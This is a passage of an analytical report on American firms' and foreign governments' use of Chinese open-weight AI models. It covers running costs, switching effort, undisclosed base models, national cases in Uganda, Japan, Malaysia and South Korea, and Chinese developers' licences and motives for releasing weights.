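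- Input costs a third of the output price for DeepSeek, the ratio Huawei charged for an older DeepSeek model, and a fifth for the American models.

| | DeepSeek V4-Pro | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output price per million tokens, April 2026 | $3.48 | $30 | $25 |
| Assumed input price per million tokens | $1.16 | $6 | $5 |
| Assistant, per month | $10,900 | $64,800 | $54,000 |
| Summaries, per month | $48,700 | $270,000 | $225,000 |
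| Total, per month | $59,600 | $334,800 | $279,000 |

On these assumptions, the American models cost five to six times as much as DeepSeek. The result depends heavily on the input price, because a support assistant takes in far more text than it produces. If DeepSeek charged half its output price for input, running the assistant on DeepSeek would cost about $15,000 a month, and the American models would cost only about four times as much. Discounts for repeated input, such as Airbnb's rules, would lower all the bills.

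The comparison also favours DeepSeek because it uses the most expensive American models. Few companies would pay for such a model to summarise phone calls. Anthropic released a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in October 2025 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. At those prices, the assistant and summaries together would cost $55,800 a month, slightly less than with DeepSeek's flagship. Small Chinese models are cheaper still, but the difference in dollars between two small models is much smaller.

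Even the largest gap in the table is modest for Airbnb. Choosing DeepSeek over OpenAI would save about $275,000 a month, or $3.3 million a year. Airbnb's revenue was $4.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so at that rate the saving would be about $17 for every $100,000 of revenue. Real costs could be several times higher if each interaction involves several models, as the agent's design suggests. But "cheap" probably mattered to Airbnb more because it saw no reason to pay extra for quality it didn't need than because it needed the savings.

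Price matters much more to Anysphere, because tokens are a large part of what its customers pay for. Suppose a programmer's requests in Cursor use 10 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens in a month. They would cost $62.50 at the Anthropic prices in the table and $13.34 at the DeepSeek prices. A $20 monthly subscription would cover only the DeepSeek bill. Composer 2 uses a different base model and Anysphere's actual costs are private, but the example shows how a cheaper model can turn a loss-making customer into a profitable one.

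Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said that companies looking for a lower upfront price will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" (Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Airbnb only partly fits this description. It wanted a cheap model, but it ran Qwen in the United States instead of using Alibaba's own service, which addressed the most obvious data risk. Where Airbnb ran the model doesn't show whether it checked the weights for other problems.

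Chinese industry experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) warned that the lawmakers' actions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They are probably right that costs would rise, but the effect would vary widely. The increase in the example would hardly affect Airbnb, while a start-up that resells AI might have to raise its prices.

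### Where the saving comes from

Airbnb pays for the servers that run Qwen's weights instead of paying by the token. As a rough estimate, the two tasks in the example would average about 18,000 tokens a second. A model with 32 billion parameters does about 64 billion calculations per token, two for each parameter, so it would need around 1,200 trillion calculations a second. An Nvidia H100 chip can sustain perhaps 400 trillion, so three chips would handle the average load, and twelve would leave plenty of room for busy hours. At the assumed $3 per chip-hour, twelve would cost about $26,000 a month, not including the engineers who maintain them.

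That is less than half the DeepSeek bill in the table. But the cost calculation doesn't depend on where the model came from. A 32-billion-parameter model from Google would need about the same chips as one from Alibaba. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b could need less computation, because it uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, though it takes up more memory. Once a company runs its own copy, the price depends mainly on the model's size and design, so low cost is a reason to choose Qwen only if a smaller Qwen does the job as well as a larger rival.

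A company that already has a copy of a model is also protected if the developer raises its prices. The chairmen argue that leading Chinese developers are selling at a loss with state support and that what begins as cheap "can become costly to depend on". DeepSeek's sudden price changes in 2026 show that this worry is reasonable for its API customers. But if Alibaba raised its prices, Airbnb would pay no more for the Qwen version it already has. The increase would affect Airbnb only when it wanted a newer model.

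### Would an American open-weight model do as well?

The House committees found that American developers offer no open-weight alternative that competes at "the price and performance the market demands". Their main evidence, reported in Bot Mutiny, is that the best American open-weight model placed tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the most recent independent ranking the committees had reviewed.

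Tenth place is weak for a country whose closed models lead the field, but Chinese models hold only six of the nine places above it. The other three could be closed models or open ones from elsewhere, and Bot Mutiny doesn't name the ranking or explain what it covered. An overall ranking is also a poor guide to how well a model does a particular job. A model can place tenth because it is worse at advanced mathematics and still write a good summary of a complaint about a broken boiler.

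An American open-weight model would probably be good enough for work like Airbnb's. Support and summaries don't usually need the largest models, and American models are popular in the middle sizes. In Lambert and Brand's figures, gpt-oss-120b had more than eight times the downloads of the leading Chinese model of similar size. AI Singapore also found little difference between Google's Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B in its tests, before or after regional training. According to Chesky, Airbnb already runs some American open models.

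Timing may explain part of Qwen's role. When Airbnb launched its agent in May 2025, OpenAI had not yet released gpt-oss, so the main American open-weight choices were Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Alibaba had just released Qwen3 in a wide range of sizes. A company testing models that spring could sensibly have picked Qwen, and a year later might have had little reason to replace a model that worked. Airbnb has not published its comparisons, so outsiders cannot check this.

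Anysphere's case supports the committees' argument better. The company wanted a base model that could compete with the best closed coding models, and it had few American options. Chinese developers have released most of the leading open models at the largest sizes, and most of the largest American ones from 2026 are built on Chinese models, according to The AI Wire. Using a weaker American base might have meant more training and a worse product.

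DoorDash falls somewhere between the two. Its code reviewer uses Kimi for the easier work, which a good mid-sized American model might manage. But the comparison its researchers announced in July was with Anthropic's closed models, so it doesn't show whether an American open model would have been enough.

American executives and analysts disagree about how much this matters. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, said in May 2026 that if a model is open source with the right licence, "it should matter less where it came from". He worried more about whether the United States was doing enough to stay at the frontier. Google sells closed models and gives away open ones, so it can profit either way. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to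 a cheaper, open alternative. The committees asked for a national effort to build American open-weight models, and the three cases partly support that request, mainly at the top end.

### How hard is it to switch?

DoorDash gave the only published estimate of how long replacing a Chinese model would take. It told the committees that replacing one Chinese model that is part of a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. Headlines about "six months" therefore describe DoorDash's hardest case. The company had an interest in making the other cases sound easy, but its claim is believable because it regularly tries many models.

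The difference probably comes from everything a company builds around a model. Suppose a delivery firm uses one to turn photographs of shop shelves into a list of what is in stock. Its engineers have fine-tuned the model on thousands of labelled pictures, and other programs expect the list in an exact format. To replace the model they would have to:

1. collect test cases, including the rare ones that caused trouble before;
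2. fine-tune the new model on the same pictures;
3. rewrite the instructions and check that the output still fits the other programs;
4. run both models side by side, then move the shops over gradually.

Each step is ordinary engineering, but the tests take time, and a mistake can let customers order food that isn't available. When an employee uses a model to draft meeting notes, the company can switch the software to another model without these steps.

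Airbnb should find it fairly easy to change the models behind its assistant, because it already combines several and must have some way to compare them. Replacing its fine-tuned summary model would take longer, though Airbnb could reuse the training examples. Anysphere would have the most to redo, because it trained Kimi's weights further to make Composer 2 and would have to repeat that training on a new base, as AI Singapore would to move from Qwen to Gemma. But coding companies release new models often, so Anysphere could change base at its next release.

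Taking a long time to switch models is less risky with open weights than with a closed model. If a developer retires a closed model on three months' notice, a customer that needs six months to switch will have no replacement for three months. DoorDash can keep running its copy of an open-weight model until a replacement is ready, unless a law or a serious security flaw forces it to stop sooner.

For that reason the chairmen's comparison with Huawei only partly works. They note that American carriers bought Huawei and ZTE network equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. Removing that equipment means sending crews to towers and buying new hardware, whereas DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models without changing any hardware. The chairmen acknowledge that models aren't physical, but argue that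 this makes the problem worse, because someone can download a model, alter it, rename it and pass it into other products. They have a good point that models can be harder to find, since a phone company knows which towers carry Huawei equipment, but a company may not know which models its suppliers use.

### Hidden base models

Until the outside developer identified Kimi in Composer 2, a business could have banned Chinese models and still had programmers using one every day through an American tool. Its security team would have had no reason to look up known faults in Kimi. Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2 required very large commercial products to credit the model, but that helps buyers only if the seller complies and puts the credit where they will see it.

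Cursor's users depend on Anysphere, and not directly on Moonshot. Anysphere holds the weights, so Composer 2 would keep working if Moonshot closed. But Anysphere could change the underlying model, for better or worse, without users noticing. When the base model is hidden, users can't decide for themselves whether a Chinese one is acceptable for their work.

The committees asked Anysphere for its communications about when to disclose the model's origin to users and investors. They have since proposed an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models behind a product. Buyers can ask for some of this information without a new rule. HaystackID, which sells legal and data services and so benefits when buyers worry about where models come from, advises companies to ask each supplier for the name, version and developer of every base model it uses. For Composer 2, the answer would have included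 Kimi K2.5 and its developer, Moonshot AI.

Spending records won't show much about companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash paid nothing to the developers of their Chinese models, so they would have no invoices from Alibaba or Moonshot. The computing costs would appear on a bill from an ordinary cloud company, which might list only the hours of chip time.

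## Which other governments have built on Chinese models, and which have refused?

Uganda's government has backed a language model built on Qwen, and a Japanese state programme supported one that appears to derive from DeepSeek. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national system using DeepSeek and Huawei chips, but the government disowned it within days. South Korea excluded a leading company from a state contest because part of its model came from Qwen. The Korean rule applies to weights from any foreign country, so it doesn't single out Chinese models.

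| Project | Base model | Public backing | Reason given | When the base became known | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda: Sunflower | Qwen3; later versions use Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 | Ministry launch and a five-year agreement | Reach citizens in their own languages | The developer names it | In use, with new versions in preview |
| Japan: Rakuten AI 3.0 | Apparently DeepSeek-V3 | State programme, including some computing power | Better AI in Japanese, at lower cost | Users found signs of it on release in March 2026 | Free to download |
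| Malaysia: 2025 plan | DeepSeek, version not specified | Announced as national, then described as private | Avoid depending on technology and rules set by others | At the launch | Disowned; a separate state project is considering Huawei chips |
| South Korea: sovereign-model contest | Teams may not reuse foreign weights | Government contest | Avoid technical subordination | During the contest, in Naver's case | Three teams passed the first round; Naver is out |

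### Uganda's Sunflower

Sunbird AI, a non-profit in Kampala, develops Sunflower, a language model meant to understand and translate Uganda's many languages. Aminah Zawedde, permanent secretary of Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance, unveiled it on 11 October 2025. In its announcement, *Uganda launches an Artificial Intelligence (AI) language model*, the ministry called Sunflower "homegrown" and contrasted it with imported systems that often overlook the country's languages and cultures.

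In *Sunflower* (2026), Sunbird AI's researchers openly state that their two models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, are based on Alibaba's Qwen3. They argue that the leading models favour the most widely spoken languages, and that a team focused on one region can cover less widely spoken ones more efficiently. They report the best comprehension scores so far in most Ugandan languages. The team and its adaptation of the model can fairly be called homegrown, but Alibaba did most of the underlying training.

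Sunbird AI's *Sunflower 14B* page reports scores of 0.419 for translation into English and 0.366 out of it. The measure, chrF, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely short sequences of letters match those in a human translation. Scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable, but both of these are too low for an agency to send out translated letters without checking them.

Sunbird AI signed a five-year agreement with the ministry to build translation tools into public services, according to Sunbird AI's *Artificial Intelligence With Social Impact*. One of these services is the Parish Development Model, a programme for people in subsistence economies, most of whom don't speak English. The agreement is better evidence of government backing than a launch ceremony, but it doesn't show how many citizens use the tools.

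These are reasons to want a model for Ugandan languages, and they would apply equally to one built on an American base. Sunbird AI has since built *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B* on a small Google model, and it can also transcribe speech. Sunbird AI has also released a preview of a version built on a newer Qwen, *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B*. Like AI Singapore, it can reuse its own data on whichever base works best.

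### Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0

Rakuten, the Japanese e-commerce and telecoms group, was much less clear about where its model came from. In December 2025 it presented Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. The company developed it under GENIAC, a programme of the economy ministry and NEDO, a state body that funds technology development. Rakuten (2025) said the model cut costs by up to 90 percent when it ran the group's own services. Rakuten (2026) published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence on 17 March and presented the release as a way to speed up AI development in Japan.

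On the model card, Rakuten credits "the best from the open-source community" without naming a base model. According to the card, the model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token, the same as DeepSeek-V3.

Users soon found the label "deepseek_v3" in the model's configuration file, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. Software uses this file to assemble the model, so Rakuten could hardly have left the information out. The Taiwanese technology blog KOCPC adds that the number of layers (61) and their width (7,168) also match DeepSeek's model, and concludes that Rakuten had merely repackaged it.

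The evidence that Rakuten reused DeepSeek's weights is strong but not conclusive, because a developer could copy DeepSeek's published design, train new weights from scratch and end up with the same configuration file. Comparing the two sets of weights would settle the matter. Rakuten's own wording suggests reuse, which would have been much cheaper. Calling the model "repackaged" also leaves out the further training on Japanese that Rakuten describes, which could have changed the model's Japanese considerably.

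If Rakuten did start from DeepSeek's weights, the MIT licence allowed it to, as long as it kept the copyright notice and the licence text, which would have taken only a few lines. According to KOCPC, critics accused Rakuten of "license laundering" for removing DeepSeek's licence and adding a notice file.

Anysphere was also slow to disclose that it had built on a Chinese model, but it was spending its own money. GENIAC gave Rakuten some computing power, according to Coinlive, so the Japanese public has a stronger claim to know what it helped pay for. A programme meant to strengthen domestic AI could reasonably support either a Japanese adaptation of DeepSeek or a new Japanese base model. The two projects build different skills, so an official comparing applications would need to know which one a company was offering.

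Rakuten would need another base, or a much larger training effort, if it wanted a successor and DeepSeek had stopped publishing weights.

### Malaysia's announcement and retraction

On 19 May 2025, Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, said the country would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend AI servers "at national scale". It would deploy 3,000 units by 2026, and DeepSeek would make one of its models available. The reason given in the launch speech was independence: without action, Malaysians risked becoming "perpetual consumers of technologies defined by others", according to The Vibes' *Malaysia launches strategic AI infrastructure with global ambition*.

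David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, responded at once, writing that "the full Chinese stack is here". Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei without explanation (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*, 2025). The trade ministry then said the project was a private initiative by a local company, Skyvast, and not part of any national programme (Free Malaysia Today, *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry*, 2025). Huawei told Lim that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government hadn't bought any (Lim, *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*, 2025).

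The plan was also smaller than "3,000 AI servers" suggests. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* reports a budget of $60 million for the AI hardware, or $20,000 for each of the 3,000 units. That is a plausible price for one AI chip but far too little for a server with eight of them. CRN Asia also refers to 3,000 chips, which would fill 375 such servers.

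DeepSeek was the least risky part of the plan, since Skyvast could have downloaded its weights without asking anyone. The Vibes also describes a "Trusted Data Zone" that would connect sites in Malaysia to Shanghai. Malaysia's control over its information depends more on what data would cross that link, and under whose law, than on where the model was made.

Malaysia has since considered Huawei again, for a larger project. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the country was leaning towards Huawei chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) sovereign AI programme, intended to give it more control over national data. Bloomberg's report, carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), relies on unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Kannan reports in *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push*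 (2026) that the state-owned operator Telekom Malaysia is to run the project. This time the project is clearly publicly funded, but the government had signed nothing when the story appeared.

Price is probably one attraction of Huawei's chips for Malaysia. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) cites Huawei's steep discounts at a time when a worldwide memory shortage is making computing expensive. Stan's *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (2026) notes that the chip under discussion, the Ascend 910C, is much less capable than Nvidia's best. A slower chip may be acceptable for running a finished model, which takes far less computing than training one.

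The legal risk to Malaysia of using the 910C is hard to judge because the American rule is ambiguous. As Stan writes, the US Commerce Department warned in 2025 that using the chip anywhere in the world could violate American export rules, but it soon removed the words "anywhere in the world" and told companies only to be aware of the risks. Malaysia could avoid the problem by buying from Nvidia, but it would then depend on American permission to import the chips.

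Choosing Huawei's chips wouldn't commit Malaysia to Chinese models, because engineers can adapt other open-weight models to run on them. It is also unclear whether the government has decided to import either the chips or the models. On 3 December 2026 the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said Malaysia had to develop its own AI capabilities and expertise "instead of merely adopting technology developed by other countries", in the words of The Star's *Home-grown AI tech and experts better than relying on others* (2026).

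### South Korea's rule against borrowed weights

South Korea's science ministry runs a contest to develop sovereign AI models and avoid "technical subordination to global leaders" (Yoo 2026, *LG, SK, Upstage teams move to next round*). LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI led the five teams in the first round.

The South Korean ministry defined a domestic model as one whose developer does everything from design to pre-training. A fine-tuned version of a foreign model doesn't qualify, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. Under this definition, Singapore's Qwen-SEA-LION and Uganda's Sunflower wouldn't count as sovereign AI, and neither would Rakuten AI 3.0 if it uses DeepSeek's weights.

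Naver, which runs South Korea's main search engine, was one of the favourites. The dispute concerned its model's vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers a language model can process. Naver had taken it from Qwen2.5-VL 32B, Alibaba's image-and-text model. Lee, in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reports a cosine similarity of 99.51 percent between the two encoders. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers match in their proportions. Encoders trained separately would score far lower, so the figure leaves little doubt that Naver used Alibaba's encoder, and the company admitted doing so.

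On 15 January 2026 the ministry excluded Naver Cloud for failing the independence requirement, because Naver had kept Alibaba's encoder weights unchanged. According to Asia Business Daily, teams could use open-source designs but had to show that they had "reinitialized and retrained" the weights on their own data. Reinitialising means replacing the trained weights with random starting values, so that the model has to learn everything again.

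Naver replied that it had an encoder of its own and that Qwen's played only a minimal role. The second claim has some merit, because an encoder of this type usually has less than a billion parameters, while Naver's whole model has 32 billion. But the model needs the encoder for every image it processes. The ministry didn't consider the reply because Naver had submitted it after the evaluation began.

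Licensing was another worry. Asia Business Daily quotes industry experts who feared that Alibaba might change Qwen's terms, and reports the ministry's position that any open-source components had to be "free from external control and interference". Because Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, this is a weak reason to reject weights a company already has, but a better reason to avoid a development plan that needs Alibaba's next encoder.

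Kim Kyungman, the ministry's director general for AI policy, said evaluators had also raised concerns about Upstage, but Upstage still passed.

Teams could earn up to 40 points from benchmarks, 35 from expert reviewers and 25 from users, according to The Investor. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, while the five teams averaged 79.7. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that only LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced. The ministry planned to add a fourth team through a new selection round open to the eliminated teams.

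### What the rule costs and what it buys

South Korea lost some of its strongest candidates. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, all said they weren't considering the extra round. Many in the industry thought the risk of trying again outweighed the benefits, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). A second public failure could damage a company's reputation even with customers who had no complaints about its products.

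Training a model from scratch also takes much more computing than adapting a base model. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter per token. The table compares Alibaba's original training of Qwen3-32B with AI Singapore's continued pre-training of it, assuming that an Nvidia H100 sustains 400 trillion calculations a second and costs $3 an hour, as in the Airbnb example.

| | Training from scratch | Continued pre-training |
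|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 36 trillion | 100 billion |
| Chip-hours | 4.8 million | 13,300 |
| Chip rental | $14.4 million | $40,000 |
| Time on 1,000 chips | 200 days | 13 hours |

These figures leave out salaries, data and failed attempts, which can cost more than the final run. Even so, a large company could afford $14 million, especially with state support. Falling behind is probably a more serious problem than the expense, because while a Korean team spends 200 days reaching the level of last year's Qwen, a competitor can start from this year's.

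Naver's case was different, because retraining an encoder takes only a small part of that effort and the company said it already had one. It could probably have complied with little effort by using its own encoder from the start.

In return, South Korea gets people who know how to train a base model. If Chinese and American developers stopped publishing weights, the Korean finalists would have recent practice, while teams that had only adapted published models would have to learn under pressure. The finalists also know what data they used, so they can check it for the cause of a fault and retrain the model, which AI Singapore can't do with Qwen or Gemma.

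South Korea still depends on foreign hardware under the rule. That dependence may grow in the short run, because training a model from scratch takes far more chips than adapting one, and Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI chips.

The rule applied to only one contest, and Chinese models are still used in South Korea. Qwen was the base for nearly half of the South Korean models in Rockbridge's 2026 count. Companies can still take the shortcut for their products that the ministry barred to contestants. Naver also remained eligible for other state work. The Korea Times (2026) reports that in September 2026 a group led by Naver Cloud beat one led by SK Telecom for a government project to develop a sovereign model for cybersecurity.

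### The fear of being cut off by Washington

Governments have long worried that the United States could block their access to American technology. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend access to two leading AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all its customers, including Americans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

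Anthropic presumably suspended access because it couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A multinational company might have to give colleagues in the same office different tools.

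Anthropic announced the suspension on 12 June, and by 1 July the department had lifted the controls and access had returned. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained the controls in detail. The interruption lasted less than three weeks and affected only two models, so most customers could have switched to another American one. But they could not know how long it would last or whether the next order would cover more models.

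Martindale (2026) reports in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that Washington could stop their projects so abruptly. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, the US government can suspend American developers' flagship products with little notice.

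DoorDash's code reviewer combines Kimi with Fable 5. The company announced it five days after access to Fable 5 returned. If the reviewer had been running in mid-June, DoorDash would have needed a substitute for Fable 5 but could have kept using Kimi, because Kimi's weights are open.

An American open-weight model would have kept working too. Fear of being cut off is therefore a reason to choose open weights over closed ones, but it favors Chinese weights only if the American open ones aren't good enough or the adopter expects the US government to restrict future releases.

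The Anthropic order also can't explain the cases in this section, because Sunflower, Rakuten AI 3.0, Malaysia's first announcement and South Korea's exclusion of Naver all date from before June 2026. No government appears to have publicly cited the order as its reason for choosing open-weight models, Chinese or otherwise. The leaders' alarm may still influence what they buy, but it isn't evidence that they have changed course.

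Malaysia comes closest, though the limits on chips are more relevant there. Nvidia has reportedly told Dell, Supermicro and other companies that build servers around its chips to stop deliveries to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Tanner, in *Nvidia's manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA*. A country can't run open-weight models without the hardware. A shortage of American servers would be a strong reason to consider Huawei, but the reported motives for Malaysia's project are control over data and, according to Semafor, price.

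Chinese officials and state media have used American restrictions to promote their own approach. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) describes state media accusing Washington of building an "AI Iron Curtain". At Shanghai's AI conference that July, President Xi Jinping promised support for open-source models and for AI as an "international public good". Countries that had just seen American models become unavailable had reason to consider the offer. But at about the same time, Chinese authorities were discussing their own limits on foreign access to Chinese models, according to *Beijing wants to curb overseas access to China's leading AI models* (The News International, 2026).

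*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, advises India to prepare for restrictions from either the United States or China. It recommends that India use several countries' technology, avoid lock-in to an American or a Chinese system, and build its own strength in selected areas such as applications, industrial data and specialised fine-tuning. This would cost much less than South Korea's approach, but it would leave India without a base model of its own if the United States and China closed off their best models at once.

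## Will Chinese developers keep releasing weights that foreigners can use?

Chinese developers cannot take back weights that foreigners have already downloaded. The files run without any contact with the developer, and Apache 2.0 grants copyright permission that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". The MIT licence and Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 contain neither word, which leaves slightly more room for legal dispute, but a developer trying to withdraw its model would still have to find the copies. Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that once people have altered the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they went.

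Future releases are less certain. Developers have good commercial reasons to keep publishing small and mid-sized models, the kind that AI Singapore and Sunbird AI build on. The record for the largest models in 2026 is mixed. Moonshot published its best model but set conditions on its use by big cloud companies, while Alibaba kept its best one closed. Beijing also drafted export rules that could affect both companies.

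### How fast does a frozen model fall behind?

A model that never changes can keep doing its original job. Airbnb's summaries of support calls won't get worse if Alibaba releases a better model. But a model's training text doesn't cover later laws or products, so someone has to supply that information, and some faults can be fixed only with further training. Customers also compare a product with its rivals, which matters a great deal to a company like Anysphere.

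Which open-weight models are best changes within months. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the newer model passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and recent models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta on a combined ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 more post-training, without training a new base model. An adopter with good data and enough chips could also improve an old model for its own purposes, as AI Singapore did with Qwen3, though probably not on all tasks.

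### Why developers give their weights away

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after R1 made DeepSeek famous. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that a company has to "expand the cake first and then take a bite of it". He also said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because people there "just don't accept your API". According to the newsletter Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was also closed and attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones.

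These accounts suggest that releasing weights helps Chinese developers reach foreign customers who are unwilling to send data to China. An American bank might refuse to send its documents there but agree to run a Chinese model on its own servers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a less commercial reason in 2024. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said it earns a company respect.

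Developers disagree about how much outsiders improve their models. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, compares Chinese laboratories to a study group in which everyone builds on everyone else's releases. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in 2025 that publishing weights doesn't help improve the base model. He thought it helped Moonshot find customers, such as a start-up that trains a legal assistant on Kimi K2. Both could be right, since rival laboratories learn how to build better models from published weights, and what a customer like the start-up learns is mostly specific to law.

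Alibaba can also earn money by selling cloud computing. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, said open source would "drive demand for AI" and so for the computing Alibaba sells. Kotasthane and colleagues report that its cloud revenue grew 34 percent in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and attribute much of the growth to developers building on Qwen. The figure doesn't show how much revenue came from those developers or from foreign customers. The best-documented foreign adopters have added little to that revenue. Airbnb, for example, runs Qwen on an American provider's servers and has paid Alibaba nothing.

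Scarce computing power may be another motive for releasing weights, because a company with few chips can let others run its model for customers. Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. Moonshot had to stop accepting new users when K3 came out, so it needed other hosts.

Kotasthane and colleagues reject chip scarcity as the main explanation. They argue that if it were right, the companies with the fewest chips would be the most open, yet Alibaba has China's largest cloud and has released the most models. They add that Meta published weights without facing any export controls, and that Chinese cloud companies have had idle capacity. These are good objections to scarcity as the explanation for every company, but they don't rule it out as Moonshot's motive. Among the most advanced models in November 2026, the company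 with fewer chips was also the more open one, since Moonshot published its flagship and Alibaba didn't.

Competition also encourages Chinese developers to release weights. If one laboratory gives away a good model, the others can't easily charge for a similar one, and free models make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their prices up. Yang predicted in March 2024 that a company with the leading model would keep it closed and that "the laggards" would publish theirs. K3.1 Pro partly tests this prediction. It beat a leading American model on at least one ranking, and Moonshot published the weights anyway, although by then the company had found a way to charge large hosts for using them.

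The Chinese state encourages open releases. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and provincial governments offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50 percent of the cloud costs of training a model. Luong adds that some provinces have offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half. Published weights also help Chinese chip makers, who can adapt their software to a popular model without waiting for its developer. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that state support has played a "substantial role" in the success of open-weight models but was not the only cause, and they warn that the support may not continue.

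### Does giving models away pay?

Training has become much more expensive. DeepSeek said training R1 cost $294,000, not counting the cost of the V3 model it was built on. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that training a leading open-weight model in 2026 costs about $200 million. The developer also pays for failed experiments and staff.

Moonshot's prices suggest how hard it is to earn that back. It charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models. If customers send three tokens for every one they receive, the average price is $6 per million tokens. Moonshot would have to sell about 33 trillion tokens through its API to take in $200 million, and it would still have to pay for the chips that generated the tokens.

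Other hosts can sell far more, but Moonshot gets only a share of their revenue. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT cites a Reuters report that Moonshot wants up to 30 percent of revenue in some agreements with hosts. It adds that the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International has disclosed a revenue-sharing deal. At 30 percent, hosts would have to sell about 111 trillion tokens of K3 to earn Moonshot $200 million. For comparison, a study of OpenRouter's traffic in 2024 and 2025 covered 100 trillion tokens across many developers' models.

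Investors have covered the gap so far. The Shanghai developer MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong, and DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026 (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). DeepSeek's $15 billion would pay for 75 training runs at $200 million each. The state also helps to cover leading developers' losses through investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House China committee. Private investors, unlike the state, will eventually want a return, and the easiest source is the large companies that now use the models for free.

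Meinhardt and colleagues called the long-term viability of these business strategies "uncertain" in December 2025. The following month, Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba between the technical team, which wanted to publish all the weights, and managers, who cared more about API revenue.

### What the licences say now

Alibaba limited one small Qwen2.5 model to research use in 2024, but by 2025 most leading Chinese releases carried Apache 2.0 or MIT licenses. Some developers have since added conditions for businesses, especially on their largest models.

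| Model | Licence | What a business has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (2025) | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices and mark changed files |
| GLM-4.5 (2025) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | MIT | Keep the copyright notice and the licence text |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Modified MIT | Also credit the model in very large products |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot's own | Credit the model in very large products; large companies that sell model access need a contract |
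| MiniMax M2.7 (2026) | MiniMax's own | Get written permission for commercial use and credit the model |

The MIT licence lets people "deal in the Software without restriction" if they keep its text with the copies. Kimi K2's licence added only the rule about credit, and the software licence database ScanCode LicenseDB still classes it as permissive in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. Moonshot doesn't describe K3's licence as open source, and Willison notes that the company consistently calls the model "open weight".

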